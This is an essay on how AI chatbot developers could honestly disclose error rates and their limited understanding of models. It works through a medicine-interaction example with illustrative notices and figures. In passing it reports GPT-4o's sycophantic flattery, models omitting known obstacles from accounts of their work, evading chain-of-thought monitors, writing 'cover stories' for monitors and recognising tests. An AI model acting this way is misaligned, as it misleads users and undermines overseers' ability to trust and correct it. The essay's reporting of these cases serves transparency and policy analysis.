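A plausible reason should add very little to anyone's trust. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time about such questions, so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. It gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the person should put the odds at

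9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 9.5 to 1

which is a probability of 90.5%. If the person instead finds a passage in the leaflet that supports the answer, and such passages exist for 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident although the answers were no more accurate, so people evidently do not make this calculation.

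Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a correct diagnosis from a similar case but gives the doctor textbook reasons for it. The reasons still help the doctor check the diagnosis, but they hide the copying, which will fail when a patient only looks like the earlier case. The model can avoid this danger by presenting the reasons as grounds for its answer, without making any claim about how it reached the diagnosis.

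Sometimes the developer can back up the stronger claim. If the chatbot searched the web and opened two pages, or used a calculator program, the service has a record of it, so the developer can check a statement like "I looked at these pages." Even then, the record shows only that the model received the information, and the model may have ignored it.

A plausible explanation is better than none when people can check it and know that it may not describe how the model reached its answer. If they assume that it does, they may be better off with no explanation, because people given no reason are more likely to ask an expert, such as a pharmacist.

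## What an honest disclosure would say

A developer that stops its chatbot from presenting invented reasons as real ones still has to tell the person with the two medicines something. At present, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each show that person one line near the text box, warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and that people should check its answers. The companies' help pages add that a chatbot may sound confident when it is wrong, or invent a quotation. These warnings are true, but they are the same for a recipe as for a question about lithium. They also leave out how little the company knows about why the mistakes happen.

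### What the system cards contain

System cards are far more candid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When answering factual questions from memory, the model declines less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. That matters to someone asking whether two medicines are safe together, because a model that guesses more may say yes more often without knowing. But Anthropic does not explain this risk in the summary, and its scores on health questions begin on page 198, whereas OpenAI put its own on page 17 of the card for GPT-6 Astra.

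Anthropic tells business customers in an information sheet that nobody understands how language models work. The Fable 5.1 card does not repeat this in its summary or its account of training, though it includes about four pages on the model's internals in a discussion of how far to trust Anthropic's own alignment tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful change in the account of training in the next version's card.

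*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists seven safety highlights from OpenAI's latest card. OpenAI reports, for example, that the new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they describe their work, and that Astra has become better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. These are useful warnings about behaviour, but OpenAI does not admit in any of the seven that it cannot explain the model's answers. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed hallucination and weak causal reasoning as known limitations, but Google could have listed these even if it understood the model perfectly.

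The closest thing to a statement of ignorance is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Under "Limitations", the company concedes that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. As a good statement of ignorance should, this names specific things the company may have wrong. But the report is about catastrophic risks, and its readers are specialists.

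### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. With each new model, the developers it covers must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Wrong answers about medicines fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns single incidents involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

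The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can comply by keeping quiet about what it does not understand. The Act's rule on redactions comes closest to requiring an admission. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see where the company has withheld information, but the rule does not show them gaps in the company's own understanding.

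European rules concentrate on regulators and deployers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to complete the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build the model into their own systems, and it has no column for users. Developers must give those companies their information without being asked, but regulators have to request theirs. According to the Commission, a separate chapter of the code on safety and security applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

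The AI Act requires developers to give deployers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. A strict regulator might decide that "limitations" includes not knowing why the model gives its answers, but the Act does not spell this out. The maker of lithium tablets has to state on the label that the mechanism is unknown, but neither California nor the EU expressly requires the same of an AI developer.

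### An update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI had to explain a failure whose cause it did not fully know. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

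OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said without hedging that the model had become sycophantic because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was longer and more hesitant. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using people's ratings, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. It mainly suspected a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs up, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery. It had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

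OpenAI knew how the model had behaved, what changes it had made to the model and how its tests had come out, but it was still guessing which changes had caused the behavior. It could have investigated by retraining the model with different combinations of the changes, but there were more than three changes, and so more than 2³ = 8 combinations. Neither account includes anything about what happened inside the network.

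The longer account also included a warning that the first had left out: before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version, so it went ahead, a decision it now called wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

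OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected people to find the change subtle. On the day of release it could have told users: "We have changed how ChatGPT learns from your ratings. We have no test for whether it flatters people, and some of our testers think this version behaves slightly oddly." All of this was true, and OpenAI could have written it without knowing the cause. The warning could have helped someone about to make a serious decision with ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

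### Staff who doubt their own models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

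The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree. Their doubts also concern models the public cannot use, and are little evidence of whether today's chatbot gives accurate information about medicines. But senior people at both companies have expressed similar fears under their own names, which makes the story hard to dismiss.

It would be reasonable for a company to disclose doubts like these when testers raised them about something users rely on and the company releases the product without resolving them. The unease about GPT-4o met that standard, and the doubts that Mills describes would meet it once a company released such a model. The Canadian judges in Halushka's case held that a research subject was entitled to opinions as well as facts, but an ordinary user has a weaker claim. If a company published every worry, its staff might also stop writing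 them down.

### A notice for the user

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that answered the question about two medicines wants to do better than one line near the text box. It could show a short notice under every answer that calls two medicines safe together. **The figures in it, and in the page for deployers below, are illustrative.**

> Ask a pharmacist before you take these medicines together. In our tests, when this chatbot said that two medicines were safe together, it was dangerously wrong about 1 time in 200. We have not tested it on questions about children, pregnancy, kidney disease, or three or more medicines. It wrote this answer without looking anything up. Its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, and we can rarely check whether it does. We changed the model on 1 November 2026 and have since repeated these tests.

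### A page for the deployer

A pharmacy chain that builds the same model into its website needs more detail than this and has staff who can use it. The developer could send the chain the following page.

| Subject | What the developer writes (illustrative figures) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model answers general questions. About 1 conversation in 50 concerns medicines. It can help people decide what to ask a pharmacist. Do not use it to choose a dose. |
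| Tests | In November 2026 we asked it 3,000 questions about pairs of medicines, taken from real conversations. Two pharmacists graded each answer separately. In 300 questions the pair was dangerous, and the model called it safe 12 times (4%). In the other 2,700 the pair was safe. The model said so 2,400 times and gave a needless warning 300 times. |
| Ordinary use | Pharmacists also checked 1,000 answers from ordinary use in which the model had called a pair safe. Six were dangerously wrong (0.6%), against 0.5% in our tests. We found signs that the model recognised the test in 15% of test conversations. |
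| Repeated errors | The 12 errors involved only five pairs, which we list separately. Asking again usually brings the same wrong answer. |
| Not tested | Children, pregnancy, kidney or liver disease, three or more medicines, languages other than English, and conversations of more than 50 messages. |
| Known about its workings | A small program that reads the model's internal activity can detect questions about combining medicines. It misses 3% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other questions. You can use it to decide when to show users a notice. |
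| Not known | We do not know how the model decides that a pair is safe, so we cannot predict what it will say about a pair we have not tested. We tried to trace 20 answers and found a clear path in four. |
| Its explanations | The model gives convincing reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. Do not present them as a record of how it reached an answer. You can show users which web pages it opened. |
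| Outside checks | Nobody outside the company has tested the model on medicines. One outside group examined it for catastrophic risks. We could edit that group's summary before it approved the final text. |
| What you should check | Test the model on the medicines your own customers take, and give them a way to reach a pharmacist. |
| Changes | We will give you 30 days' notice before we replace the model, and will repeat these tests. If we discover a dangerous error, we will tell you within 24 hours so that you can warn people in the chat. Report any harm to us at the address below. |

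The entry on outside checks follows a good example from METR (2026), which began a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note on its independence. METR disclosed that nobody paid it for the work, that it wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then edit the text before METR signed off. METR also said that the tests relied on limited access, and referred readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

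The entry on ordinary use addresses cheema's complaint about Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness. A deployer who reads only that the model seemed to recognise 15% of the tests cannot tell whether this affected its answers. The similar error rates in tests and in ordinary use suggest that it made little difference for this kind of question, though six errors are too few to be sure.

### One test, three error rates

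The 12 errors give a different rate depending on what the developer divides them by. Out of all 3,000 questions, they come to 1 in 250. Out of the 300 questions about dangerous pairs, they come to 1 in 25. A company that wanted to look good would publish the first, and a critic would quote the second. Neither is what the user needs. The person already has a "yes" from the chatbot and wants to know how often a "yes" is dangerous:

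12 ÷ (2,400 + 12) ≈ 0.5%, or about 1 in 200

This rate depends on what people ask. In the test, 10% of the questions concerned dangerous pairs. Suppose a hospital's patients take stronger drugs, and 30% of their questions do. Out of 1,000 questions, 300 would concern dangerous pairs, and the model would call 4% of those, or 12, safe. It would also call about 622 of the 700 safe pairs safe. For these patients the rate is

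12 ÷ (622 + 12) ≈ 1.9%, or about 1 in 53

The hospital would mislead its patients if it copied "1 time in 200" from the developer's own chatbot. The hospital can work out the right figure because the developer gave it the counts and not just a percentage.

### Testing the lines

Each sentence in the user notice has to be true, help the person decide something and be worth the time it takes to read.

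The advice to ask a pharmacist depends on the error rate. At one in 200, by the earlier calculation, even someone who lives an hour from a pharmacist should check. If a better model lowered the rate to one in 10,000, the developer could drop the advice.

The sentence about untested cases is useless to most people but may be the most important one for somebody with kidney disease. The developer could add liver disease, long conversations and every language except English, as it does for deployers, but each addition makes people more likely to skip the whole notice. The developer should keep only the cases that are both common and dangerous. It can also ask users about those cases in the chat and show only the warning that applies.

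The software should display "It wrote this answer without looking anything up" only if the service's records show that the model opened no web page or database. If the model did open one, the software should show a link instead. The sentence is for the many people who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers.

In the next sentence of the notice, the company tells the person not to treat the chatbot's reason as evidence and admits that it can rarely check the reason either. This is more useful than "We do not understand how this model works," which is more dramatic but partly false, and does not help the person decide anything.

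The date shows that the error rate belongs to the model now in use. That claim becomes false if the developer changes the model without repeating the tests, so the company has a reason to repeat them. Doing so would take real work because new models come out so often. Anthropic issued the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The next Fable model followed on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers also need to put news of changes where users will see it, because someone holding two packets of tablets will not look in a change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

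The notice has 87 words and takes about 20 seconds to read, which is short enough to include when a user asks about medicines but much too long to include with every answer. It scores 8.0 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, just within the reading level set for the software engineering students.

The entry on repeated errors on the deployer's page is true and useful, but it still fails, because a developer that knows of five dangerous pairs should do more than list them. Within a day, it can stop the chatbot from calling those pairs safe, and it can then test the model again with new questions. The entry should report which errors the developer has corrected and how many new ones it found.

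### What each view would change

Those who think tested performance is enough would keep the error rate and the list of untested cases. They would delete the sentence about the chatbot's reasons and the account of what the developer does and does not know about how the model works. London would probably also ask for a trial that counts how many people come to harm after following the chatbot's advice, which neither text mentions. He would want the developer to discourage questions on topics it has not tested, such as pregnancy. When a mistake could be grave, that is better than a warning, and the chatbot could refer a pregnant woman to a pharmacist.

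People who believe users are owed reasons would want more from the notice, because it warns against one explanation without offering another. They would add the passage about the combination from the medicine's leaflet, and the developer should agree to this wherever it can find such a passage. If a bank used the model to refuse a loan, however, no such notice would satisfy them, because the applicant needs the bank's actual reason.

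If developers must disclose their ignorance itself, an honest disclosure would also say, "Nobody, including the company that made it, fully understands how this chatbot works." People learn something from this sentence only the first time they read it, so the developer should show it when someone first opens the chatbot and leave it out of the notice under each answer.

Supporters of outside examiners would cut the user notice to its first sentence and give the rest to deployers and examiners. They also would not let the developer arrange the grading of its own chatbot. They are right about the grading, and independent pharmacists should repeat the test. But the notice should keep more than its first sentence, because people in experiments used warnings about particular answers, and the error rate lets someone who lives far from a pharmacy judge whether the trip is worth it.

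### Would it scare people off?

A developer might fear that people who read "dangerously wrong" will stop using the chatbot. Whether that is bad depends on what they do instead. If they call a pharmacist, the notice has worked, because with the earlier figures, following the chatbot's "yes" carries an expected harm of €20,000 ÷ 200 = €100, while the call costs €5.

But some people who give up on the chatbot will not ask anyone else. In the illustrative test, one question in ten concerned a dangerous pair, so a person who takes the tablets without asking runs a risk of about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 200 for a person who asks the chatbot and follows its "yes". A notice that stopped people asking could do more harm than the errors it describes. That is a good reason to show the notice after the answer and to begin it with what to do next. The experiments on public facts also suggest that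 admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly.

The objection is stronger where people have no pharmacist to ask, as may be true of some users of the health chatbots in Ghana. A deployer there should name whatever help is available, such as a telephone line or the leaflet in the box. Someone with no alternative may reasonably follow the chatbot, and can at least learn from the notice how large the risk is.

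The developer may also lose customers by being honest. A company that publishes "1 time in 200" will look worse than a competitor that has never counted its errors, as surgery looked worse than the coil in Estrada's case. No developer can solve this alone, but regulators could by requiring every company whose chatbot answers such questions to run the same test and publish the result.

### Would it mainly protect the company?

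Lawyers might welcome the notice as protection against liability. If someone takes the tablets and falls ill, the company can point out that it told them to ask a pharmacist. Hatherley feared that disclosure would be abused in this way.

However, a specific notice protects the company less than a vague one, so a company that wanted only to protect itself would probably keep the vague warning. "Can make mistakes" commits the company to nothing and doesn't reveal what it knew. A developer that publishes a count of 12 dangerous errors has put its knowledge in writing, and an injured user's lawyer will ask what it did about them. The promise to report new errors within 24 hours creates another duty that the company can fail to meet.

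A developer could still abuse disclosure by disclosing a fault instead of fixing it because that is cheaper. It could reduce that risk by adding a sentence to the deployer's page and to its own terms of use: "Nothing here reduces our responsibility for errors that we could reasonably have prevented." If the developer's lawyers refuse, users have some reason to think that it wants the notice for its own protection.
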